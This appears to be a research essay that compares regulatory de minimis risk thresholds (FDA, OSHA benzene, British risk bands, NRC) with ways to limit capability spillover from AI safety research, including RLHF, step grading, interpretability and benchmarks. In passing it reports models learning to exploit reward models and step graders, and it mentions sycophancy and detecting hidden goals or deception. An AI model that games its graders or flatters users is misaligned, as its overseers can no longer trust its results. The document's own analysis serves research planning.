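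Some companies wanted to decide for themselves whether they were below the threshold. The FDA refused, partly on legal grounds and partly because qualified experts disagree about which assumptions to make. If a test doesn't detect a chemical, for instance, one expert might assume that it is present at the full detection limit and another at half of it. The FDA also wanted to know which chemicals companies were using. Its staff could usually review a request in three to four months, compared with one to two years for a full petition. Any manufacturer can rely on an exemption if it uses the chemical in the same way. The programme was still running in April 2026, the date of the FDA's public list of exemptions, *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*.

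In principle, a funder could use this method to set a limit on capability spillover. Nobody yet has spillover measurements from several hundred finished safety projects, but a funder that had them could plot them and set a threshold that most unmeasured projects would probably meet.

### Additives and their impurities

With Green No. 5, the FDA gained more flexibility under the Delaney Clause by judging the dye separately from its carcinogenic impurity. Such an impurity must still meet the general safety rule for additives, so the FDA estimates its risk and decides whether there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. The Sixth Circuit appeals court approved this approach in *Scott v. FDA* (1984).

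The packaging rule includes a simple version of the test. A packaging chemical may contain a carcinogenic impurity only if the impurity's TD50 is above 6.25 milligrams per kilogram a day. Since the impurity makes up only a small part of the chemical, its risk should then be well below 1 in a million.

Richard Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how such steps made the agency progressively more confident in calculating risks. The impurity policy makes chemical sense, because a sensitive enough test would find a trace of some carcinogen in a great many substances. But it makes legality depend on what counts as "the additive". Orange No. 17 was illegal at a risk of 1 in 19 billion because the dye itself was a carcinogen, while an impurity in another dye could be legal at a risk thousands of times higher. Anyone limiting spillover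 will have to decide whether the limit covers a whole project or each technique in it, and a careless answer would produce the same kind of inconsistency.

### Where one in a million came from

In 1991 a consulting toxicologist tried to find out why so many agencies treated a cancer risk of 1 in a million as acceptable. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) describes calls to the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others. None of the agencies could name the source of the figure. An official at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person thought the figure was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another assumed that somebody had liked the phrase.

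Kelly traced the figure to a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the ensuing panic nearly ruined the industry. The government then asked the National Cancer Institute how to establish safe levels of carcinogens. Two of its scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, published a method in 1961. Crump (2018) explains that the method was new in assuming that every dose carries some risk, however small. Its users therefore have to decide how much risk to call safe. Mantel and Bryan used 1 in 100 million. When later asked how they had chosen it, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

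The FDA needed such a number to decide how sensitive the "no residue" test for animal drugs had to be. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes with extracts from the FDA's notices, shows that the FDA proposed 1 in 100 million in 1973, calling it "arbitrary but conservative", and switched to 1 in a million in 1977.

The FDA explained the switch in 1979, saying the stricter figure had been "unduly limiting" without doing much for public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it was difficult to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and said it had taken the more cautious level.

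Kelly calls the figure completely arbitrary and says there was virtually no public debate, with only two comments on the proposal. The FDA's 1979 notice mentions "many comments" that the earlier figure was too strict, so there was probably more argument than Kelly found. The FDA also had reasons to choose a very small number and not to go even smaller, but its only reason for choosing 1 in a million over, say, 1 in 300,000 was the appeal of a round number.

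Kelly is more persuasive about how the 1 in a million figure was later used. The FDA meant it as a screening level, below which it would not spend time on a risk, but other agencies began to use it as the most risk anybody should have to accept. Kelly compares this to treating one mile an hour as practically standing still and then making it the highway speed limit. The mistake was expensive in hazardous-waste clean-ups. Yet Kelly also cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies in practice tolerated a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

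Some agencies now use both figures. The National Academies describe a policy on air pollution under which the EPA might accept a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, but aims to keep the risk to no more than 1 in a million for as many people as possible. In *Finkel, Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2024) calls one-in-a-million levels important and standard, and finds support for them in research on the risks people say they would accept.

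The dose matched to a given risk is also partly a convention. Drug regulators use the FDA's 1.5 micrograms a day for impurities that can damage DNA, but *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* associates that dose with a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the FDA's figure. It also excludes some especially potent families of chemicals. European food regulators use a stricter screening level for chemicals that may damage DNA. *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants in food* applies that level, which is 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, or 0.15 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person.

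### The benzene case

In the 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and set each limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many lives this would save.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. Before regulating, OSHA therefore had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a 1-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well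 consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

The risks in those examples differ by a factor of a million, and the justices left OSHA to decide how to treat risks in between. Stevens also said that OSHA could use cautious assumptions and did not need anything like scientific certainty. As *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains, the decision strongly encouraged US agencies to calculate risks before deciding which ones to regulate.

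OSHA did the calculation and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. It estimated that exposure over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. On those figures, the rule had been strongly justified from the start, and workers waited nine years for it because OSHA had not done the calculation earlier.

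The benzene test puts the burden of proof on the regulator, while the FDA's packaging rule puts it on the company. Who bears the burden can matter more than where the limit is set. If nobody has measured a hazard, the FDA's approach keeps the product off the market, while the benzene test lets it stay. Nobody has measured the capability spillover from most safety research, so a limit of any size would stop nearly all of it if researchers had to prove they were under the limit, and almost none if the regulator had to prove they were over it.

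### Three bands in Britain

British regulators divide risks into three bands. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, first set out the scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. It extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

An individual's annual risk of death is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors will not usually ask for it to be reduced further. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

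"Reasonably practicable" has had a fairly definite meaning since a 1949 case about a coal miner's death. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a machine guard would cut the annual risk of death for 100 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent a tenth of a death on average. The 2001 document valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the guard worth about £100,000. A cost of £110,000 would not justify refusing to install it, but a cost of £2 million probably would. In court, the employer has to prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable.

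The regulators took the boundaries from risks that people already ran. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the worst that any large group of workers faced in dangerous industries, and 1 in 10,000 was close to the average risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s. The lower boundary of 1 in a million is also a yearly risk, which adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years, so it is much looser than the FDA's figure of 1 in a million over a lifetime. But it covers death from any cause at a workplace, whereas the FDA's figure covers cancer from a single chemical.

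The British scheme does not use a single number to separate safe from unsafe. An employer just under the upper limit still has to keep improving safety, while one near the bottom can disregard trivial risks. The drawback is a large middle band where decisions depend on case-by-case judgement and on inspectors who know enough to challenge an employer's estimate of what a precaution would cost.

### The radiation exemption that Congress revoked

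In 1985 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work out when radioactive waste was harmless enough to exempt from its rules. In July 1990 the commission published a broader policy, "Below Regulatory Concern", which also covered consumer products, recycled metal and the sites of closed facilities. The policy set the criteria that later exemptions would have to meet, but exempted nothing itself.

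A practice could qualify if it exposed no individual to more than 10 millirem of radiation a year, about a thirtieth of what Americans receive from natural sources. For widely distributed products, the commission set an interim limit of 1 millirem. It also limited the total dose from each practice, the sum of everyone's individual doses, to 1,000 person-rem a year. On the commission's assumptions, that total would cause about one death every two years.

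An annual dose of 10 millirem carried an estimated lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2,900. This was roughly 350 times the FDA's level for packaging, which made it hard to present as trivial. Opponents also asked how many exemptions one person might encounter. The commission was then adopting an overall limit of 100 millirem a year for members of the public, and ten exempt practices at 10 millirem each would use up all of it. The commission had set the 1-millirem limit because it did not yet know how often people would be exposed to several practices at once, but it did not cap the number of practices.

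Environmental groups, local governments and several states fought the policy. Many people expected radioactive waste to end up in ordinary landfills and radioactive metal in household goods, with no label. The commission suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate a compromise, but important opponents would not take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and let states regulate any waste that the commission might exempt in future.

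The scientific case for the American policy was not obviously worse than the case for other limits in use at the time. The British upper limit for the public, for example, permits a much higher risk. But the British scheme requires employers to keep reducing a risk that high, while the American policy would have let companies stop. The policy would also have saved money for some people while others bore the risk, and its name made it sound as though the commission had decided not to care. The worry about accumulation was not the only reason the policy failed, but it was the objection the commission was least able to answer.

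### Many small exemptions

The FDA faced the same worry on a smaller scale in its 1995 rule, which has a separate threshold for packaging chemicals already approved as food ingredients. The packaging may add no more than 1% of the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely eat every day. When a commenter suggested that the FDA might later raise this figure, the agency answered that one chemical could receive exemptions for several uses. Ten uses at 1% each would add a tenth of the acceptable intake, which is usually tolerable, but ten at 5% each would add half, and people already consume some chemicals at close to the acceptable level.

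Philosophers have turned this practical worry into a general objection to de minimis limits. In *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002), Martin Peterson distinguishes several ways of drawing the line: at a particular probability, at the point where nobody could detect the harm, or at the level that occurs in nature. If the line is a particular probability, whether a risk falls below it depends on how one describes the risk. Suppose someone has swallowed a poison that is certain to kill them within 30 days, with every second equally likely. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chance of death in any given second is below 1 in a million, and someone who ignored every risk that small would ignore a certain death.

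Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that adding up the small risks before comparing them with the limit would defeat the principle's purpose. People would have to identify and estimate every small risk, which is the work the principle was meant to spare them. So the principle either requires people to ignore risks they plainly should not ignore, or is no use to anyone with limited time and information. They conclude that it has no place in a theory of how people ought to make decisions.

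If the arithmetic is right, this objection to a theory of rational choice seems to me hard to escape. But a regulator only needs a rule about what to examine closely. The rule can fix in advance the unit it applies to, so that nobody can divide a risk to get under the limit. It can also divide the work, so that the person who approves one packaging chemical does not have to add up all the others, provided that somebody else checks the total from time to time. That person can estimate the total from a sample. If a check of 50 exemptions out of 1,000 suggests that the total is too high, the agency can lower the limit for each.

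This reply works only if someone tracks the total, so a limit on single items can't be justified just because each item is small. The commission's policy failed this test because it capped the dose from each practice but not the number of practices. A spillover limit for single projects would have the same weakness. A company could split one large project into ten small ones, and even if no company did this, a thousand projects could each stay under the limit and together speed up AI a good deal.

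### The standards compared

| Standard | What it limits | Number | How regulators reached it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA packaging threshold (1995) | An untested chemical that migrates from packaging into food | 0.5 parts per billion of the diet | Potencies of 477 carcinogens, combined with a 1-in-a-million lifetime risk | The company must show that migration is low enough and that nothing marks the chemical as a carcinogen |
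| FDA threshold for approved ingredients (1995) | Extra intake from using a food ingredient in packaging | 1% of the acceptable daily intake | A share small enough to fall within the safety margin or the error in the intake estimate | The company must show that the extra intake is low enough |
| FDA impurity policy (*Scott v. FDA*, 1984) | A carcinogenic trace in an additive that does not itself cause cancer | No number in the law; the FDA treats 1 in a million as very low | Case-by-case risk estimates | The company must show a reasonable certainty of no harm |
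| FDA rule on animal drugs (1977, later revised) | Residues of carcinogenic drugs in meat, milk and eggs | 1-in-a-million lifetime risk | A choice among round numbers, after a first proposal of 1 in 100 million | The drug maker must supply a sensitive enough test |
| Benzene test (1980) | OSHA's power to regulate workplace hazards | None; 1 in 1,000 may be significant, 1 in a billion is not | Examples in the Supreme Court's opinion | OSHA must show a significant risk |
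| British three bands (1988, 2001) | An individual's annual risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Comparison with risks people already ran | The employer must show that further precautions are not reasonably practicable |
| "Below Regulatory Concern" (1990, revoked 1992) | Radiation from each exempt practice | 10 millirem a year per person, 1 for widespread products; 1,000 person-rem in total | Estimated cancer risk and comparison with natural radiation | The applicant would have had to show that the practice met the criteria |

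## Finding the ways a safety project can advance capabilities

Capability gains from safety research are hard to trace because they can come from several sources. A project might produce a method that makes models more useful, a better training signal, an insight into how models work, a test that developers later train on, or AI that automates research. Before setting a limit, someone has to work out which of these a project contains and how good the evidence is that they advance capabilities. It also matters whether others would soon have found the same thing.

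### Human feedback and more useful models

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text plausibly but may not do what a person asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games, is one way to fix this.

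*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The team then trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

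The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, alignment was a better investment than larger models.

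It is less clear that the tuned models were more capable. They did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team could undo most but not all of the loss. GPT-3 could also do many of the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully. RLHF seems mostly to have made the model's existing abilities easier to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika still treat this kind of training as a source of spillover, because users prefer smarter models, so rewarding a model for pleasing users across many tasks partly rewards general ability. They suggest training on more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

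*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model for helpfulness, and that its performance on complex reasoning can then fall. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) lists fewer hallucinations (invented facts), better instruction following and less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the advances that made the model more useful. All three are also aims of safety research.

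RLHF's larger effect on capabilities may have come through money. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team, defended the research in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers learn more about how human feedback fails by building systems that use it than by speculating. More ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same machinery. On capabilities, he thought that training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also expected that holding back useful AI would lead to more abrupt progress later. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020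 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, which put the two sides closer than they first seemed. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI than most investment does.

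They disagreed more sharply about whether others would have built RLHF. Christiano thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built it, or something equally good, without him. The critic replied that there was no clearly independent example, because the team's leader was himself motivated by safety and the only other company with a comparable system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it looked hard to sell. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but this was only an outsider's guess.

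There is strong evidence that RLHF made chatbots more useful, but estimates of how much it sped up AI progress are guesses that range from a few days to 16 weeks. Christiano also conceded that most of the safety work meant to build on RLHF failed with models of GPT-3's size and only started working later, so researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and done other safety work in the meantime. The same point applies to other projects, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar advice to researchers who want to advance capabilities in order to study a safety problem. Many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, so these researchers can work on those while they wait.

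### Grading each step of a model's reasoning

A model rewarded only for correct final answers may learn faulty reasoning that happens to produce them. In the worst case, it could learn to exploit the grading. One remedy is to grade each step, which rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve of. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

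"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes a step grader, usually called a process reward model, trained on about 800,000 labels. People were paid to label the steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so a solution with three steps, each 90% likely to be correct, scores about 73%. For each test problem, the model wrote many solutions, and the grader chose one. Its choice was correct on 78.2% of problems from a test called MATH. On 234 questions from recent exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

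Safety methods often make a model perform worse, which researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues reported a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. A spillover limit would count the same gain against the method.

Others soon took up step grading to improve performance. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the human labels with automatic ones. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have extended step graders from mathematics to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) improved the search for good solutions with step graders by 17% to 35% on average. *VeriGate* (2026)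 reports that step graders make learning more efficient but warns that models can learn to exploit the graders' mistakes.

It is unclear how much step grading contributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have driven much of the recent progress in AI. Hunter Lightman's team at OpenAI was "considered instrumental" to the company's reasoning models, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, but that doesn't show that step grading was the part of the team's work that mattered. Lightman also described the team's early work as an attempt to make models better at mathematical reasoning, so it had a capability aim as well as a safety one.

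DeepSeek's experience suggests that it wasn't. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company tried step graders early in its work on its reasoning model R1, then dropped them. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step outside mathematics or to judge whether one was correct, and it expected the model to exploit the grader. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate step graders gave R1 and another reasoning model little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote among the model's own answers.

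Step grading therefore clearly improved mathematical performance in 2023, but it probably was not necessary for reasoning models. Other researchers had also already done similar work or were close to doing it. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of grading on grade-school mathematics and found that step grading reached about the same accuracy with less data.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, OpenAI trained a strong model in 2024 to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, which also made them easier for people to check. A year later, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was increasingly training its models with a "universal verifier" that automatically rates their answers. The verifier might have grown out of the 2024 work, but no public evidence connects them.

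### Interpretability and the design of new models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that many hope to detect problems, such as deception, that a model's behaviour in tests would not reveal. This research could also advance capabilities, because someone who understands why a model works may be able to build a better one. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a mathematical proposal for funding alignment research, calls interpretability dual-use for a similar reason and allows for some of the fund's money to advance capabilities instead.

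The best example involves induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text mentions a Ming vase and "Ming" later appears again, an induction head predicts "vase". Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were looking for an alternative to attention, the mechanism that lets most language models look back over a text, that needs less computation. They used a small test based on induction heads to find what existing alternatives did badly, and designed a new one, H3, to do it well. Dao and Albert Gu ran a similar test on Mamba, a related design from 2023. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, combine Mamba-style layers with attention.

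An interpretability finding did influence a line of new designs by helping the designers diagnose a weakness, but the approach behind H3 and Mamba already existed. Researchers had also used similar memory tests for years, so they would probably have found the weakness before long without the finding. No good public evidence shows that interpretability has greatly improved any of the most capable models, though companies publish little about how they design their models.

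Interpretability research can also change a model's design without making the model more capable. Barez and colleagues cover several ways to train a model to be easier to understand, such as removing most of the connections between its parts. These changes are made for safety and may well reduce performance. Research that traces a model's abilities to its training data, also covered in the survey, is more likely to advance capabilities. A safety team could use it to find the data behind a dangerous behavior, but a company could also use it to choose data that make its next model more capable.

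### Safety tests that become training targets

Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage safety researchers to build benchmarks, because a good benchmark makes a vague goal concrete and attracts other researchers to it. But a test for a dangerous ability also gives developers a way to improve that ability. They might use the test only to choose between versions of a model, or train directly on its tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, is a mild example. OpenAI prepared it in 2024 from an existing academic test, partly to track whether its models were becoming able to act autonomously in dangerous ways. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* used results on 477 of the tasks to advertise two new models' coding ability. The effect on capabilities was probably small, since companies were already competing on the academic version. Publishing a score also doesn't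 show that a company trained on the test.

The MATH test shows how easily test questions can become training material. Lightman and colleagues needed more problems to train their graders on, so they took 4,500 from the test set and kept only 500 for testing. They were open about it and tested only on the problems they had held back, so their results were still valid. MATH was a test of ability and not of safety, but nothing about a safety test would prevent the same thing. (Dan Hendrycks, who later warned about spillover, led the team that created MATH.)

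The risk is greater with an environment, a simulated setting in which a model acts and a program scores the result. Suppose a safety team builds a copy of an office network to see whether a model will steal passwords. A developer who wanted a model that was better at hacking could train it in the same environment, almost unchanged. How much this speeds up the developer's work depends on how hard the environment would be to replace. Someone could recreate a short quiz in an afternoon, but experts might need a year to recreate a realistic network. There is little direct evidence on this effect because companies rarely disclose the tasks they train models on.

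### AI that automates research

AI agents can already do some of the work of safety research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Capability research consists of much the same work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That figure measures effort, not progress, and covers all of OpenAI's research, but it shows that large-scale automation does not depend on safety researchers.

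So far, safety research has probably benefited more from capability research than the reverse, since safety teams use general-purpose agents that companies built for other reasons. An automated safety project can therefore advance capabilities only through what the team adds to those agents. A team that asks an ordinary coding agent to run its experiments adds very little, but one that trains an agent to come up with hypotheses about a model, test them and judge whether the evidence supports them has built an agent that could also research training methods. Barez and colleagues discuss agents that automate interpretability and propose guardrails for them.

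AI companies have strong reasons to build such research agents themselves, so a safety team is unlikely to be years ahead of them. But even a small lead could matter, because a general improvement in research agents benefits capabilities more than safety. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fierce competition encourages companies to devote most of their AI labour to capabilities. Suppose a company uses 95% of its agents for capability research and 5% for safety, and a safety team finds a way to make all of them 10% more productive. Capability research then gains 19 times as much extra work as safety research. The safety team could reduce this imbalance by building something useful only for safety, such as an agent that looks for hidden goals in a model.

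### Narrowing a project to its safety part

A researcher can sometimes keep the safety gain and drop most of the capability spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika's division of truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty helps show how. The three are easy to confuse in practice, and a promise to "reduce hallucinations" could involve any of them. In 2025 Scientific American interviewed OpenAI researchers about a model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and described their work both as a step towards solving the hallucination problem and as something that could help lead to artificial general intelligence.

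It can also be unclear from a better score which of the three has improved. One common score for a model's confidence is the squared gap between the probability it states and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly but always claims to be 95% sure. Its average score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If a researcher teaches it to claim 70%, the score improves to 0.21. If the researcher instead teaches it more facts, so that it gets 80% right but still claims 95%, the score improves further, to about 0.18, even though the chatbot is still overconfident.

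To work on calibration alone, the researcher can keep the chatbot's answers fixed and train only the confidence it states. Any improvement then has to come from better calibration. The researcher can similarly separate honesty from knowledge by asking a question twice, first neutrally and then after the user has expressed a wrong opinion. If the chatbot gives the right answer the first time and agrees with the user the second time, it has the knowledge but isn't using it honestly. Training on those cases alone should teach it few new facts.

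A project narrowed in this way can still advance capabilities indirectly, by raising revenue. A hospital or a bank would pay more for a chatbot that flags its uncertain answers, and some of the money might fund more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of spillover covers only the model's own capabilities, so it excludes this effect. The dispute over RLHF was largely about this effect, and anyone setting a limit has to say whether it counts.

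### Work with little reported spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example of a safe area is anomaly detection, which helps a system notice inputs unlike anything it was trained on. They plotted how well image classifiers detect anomalies against their accuracy on ordinary images. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve the detection score just by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improve detection without a matching gain in accuracy.

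A newer example is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic texts about AI to a model's pretraining data to influence its later behaviour. This changed general capabilities only marginally, apparently for the worse. Defences against inputs designed to fool a model also tend to reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

These results are encouraging, but safety researchers have more reason to look for capability losses than for gains. A loss makes companies less willing to adopt a method, so researchers check for it and try to reduce it. Few check whether somebody else could use the method to make a model more capable. A lack of reported spillover is therefore weaker evidence that a method has none when nobody outside safety research has tried to use it.

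### A checklist, and a project to try it on

A researcher or funder can go through these questions before a project starts:

1. What failure is the project meant to prevent, and what would count as success if the model learned nothing new?
2. Would a product team want the result, even if it had no interest in safety?
3. Does the project produce a reward, a grader or labelled data that would also work on ordinary tasks?
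4. Could its findings help someone design a model or choose training data?
5. Could a developer train on its tests or environments?
6. Does it improve research agents in general, or only for safety work?
7. For each "yes", who else is working on the same thing, and how soon would they finish?
8. Can the team drop or change the part that causes the spillover without losing the safety gain?
9. Could someone misuse the result?

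The last question is included because a safety method can increase the danger of misuse without making a model more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour can also help malicious users control it, and that every technical paper on alignment should include a short assessment of this risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that, once the work is under way, the team measure its effect on the safety goal and on general capabilities.

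Suppose a university group applies for a grant to stop an open-weight chatbot (one that anybody can download and modify) from giving confident but false medical advice. The group plans to write 10,000 medical questions, have doctors check the answers, and train the chatbot by rewarding correct answers. The group will also examine the model's internals for signs that its answers conflict with what it internally represents as true. An ordinary coding agent will run the experiments.

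The project would succeed if the chatbot stated high confidence in fewer wrong answers, even if it learned no new medicine. The reward for correct answers goes further than this goal requires by teaching the chatbot medicine. AI companies already train their models on medical questions, so this reward would probably add little to capabilities overall, but for the same reason it is a poor use of a safety grant. The group should drop the reward, keep the answers fixed and train only the chatbot's stated confidence.

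The question set is harder to deal with because the group still needs it to find out when the chatbot is wrong, but any developer who obtained it could use it for training. Ten thousand answers checked by doctors would be expensive to reproduce, so the group should consider whether 1,000 would be enough. The study of the model's internal activity is unlikely to help anyone design a better model, and the coding agent adds nothing that others don't already have. Misuse seems a minor concern because the chatbot would learn no new medicine, though knowing which answers to trust might help someone looking for dangerous advice.

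With these changes, the project would have little direct effect on capabilities. It would still make the chatbot more attractive to hospitals, and a funder who counts commercial effects as spillover would have to decide whether safer medical advice justifies that effect.

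## Choosing what kind of limit to set

Narrowing a project removes some of its capability spillover but rarely all of it, so a funder still needs a rule for what remains. Some researchers think the spillover from safety work is too small to affect which projects to choose. Others want a strict rule because they do not trust researchers to judge their own spillover. Both sides rely on guesses, but they state them clearly enough to show what would have to be true for each side to be right.

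### Five clauses

A funder could put any one of these clauses in its grant terms:

1. No limit: "Safety must be the project's main aim. Applicants need not estimate its effect on general capabilities, and the funder will not consider that effect."
2. Minimal spillover: "Applicants must design the project to produce no measurable gain in general capabilities. If a gain appears, they must stop the part of the work that causes it."
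3. De minimis limit: "The funder will reject any project likely to bring AI capabilities forward by more than 0.1 days, and will ignore smaller effects."
4. Minimum ratio: "For each day by which a project brings capabilities forward, it must bring safety forward by at least ten days."
5. Case-by-case weighing: "The funder will support a project if its expected benefits exceed all its expected harms, including the harm of faster capability progress. The funder will record its estimates of both."

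The figures of 0.1 days and ten to one are placeholders. A day of safety progress is the progress all safety researchers together would normally make in a day. The minimal-spillover clause is a zero rule in practice and, like the Delaney Clause, would become stricter as tests improved.

### Christiano's case for no limit

Paul Christiano, who defended his own work on RLHF, put numbers on the question in a comment on Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company. Other things being equal, he wanted researchers to pick topics that speed up capabilities as little as possible. He just didn't think this should count for much when they choose a project. His model has three quantities:

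- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover, compared with how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how bad it is to bring capabilities forward by a month, compared with how good it is to bring safety research forward by a month. He guessed that it is 10 times as bad.

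The harm of spillover, as a fraction of the value of the safety work, is A × B × C. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety, so A is 10%. In a month, they produce a month of safety progress. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have advanced capabilities by about 0.1 months. Suppose their safety work advances capabilities by a tenth of that, or 0.01 months, so B is 10%. If each month of capability progress cancels 10 months of safety progress, C is 10 and the harm is 0.1 months of safety progress, or 10% of the value of the safety work. With only 10 safety researchers, it would be 1%.

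C is greater than 1 because faster AI leaves less time for everyone preparing for it, including legislators and security engineers as well as safety researchers. If safety research makes up a tenth of all useful preparation, losing a month of all preparation is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research. Christiano thought his estimate was unbalanced because it counted other kinds of preparation but assumed that only research brings advanced AI closer. He attributed less than 30% of that progress to research, and the rest to more computing power, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. After correcting for this, he estimated the harm at about 1% of the value of safety work.

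Safety work breaks even when A × B × C = 1, that is, when B = 1/(A × C). The table keeps C at 10 and shows the harm as a share of the value of safety work.

| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano's guess) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
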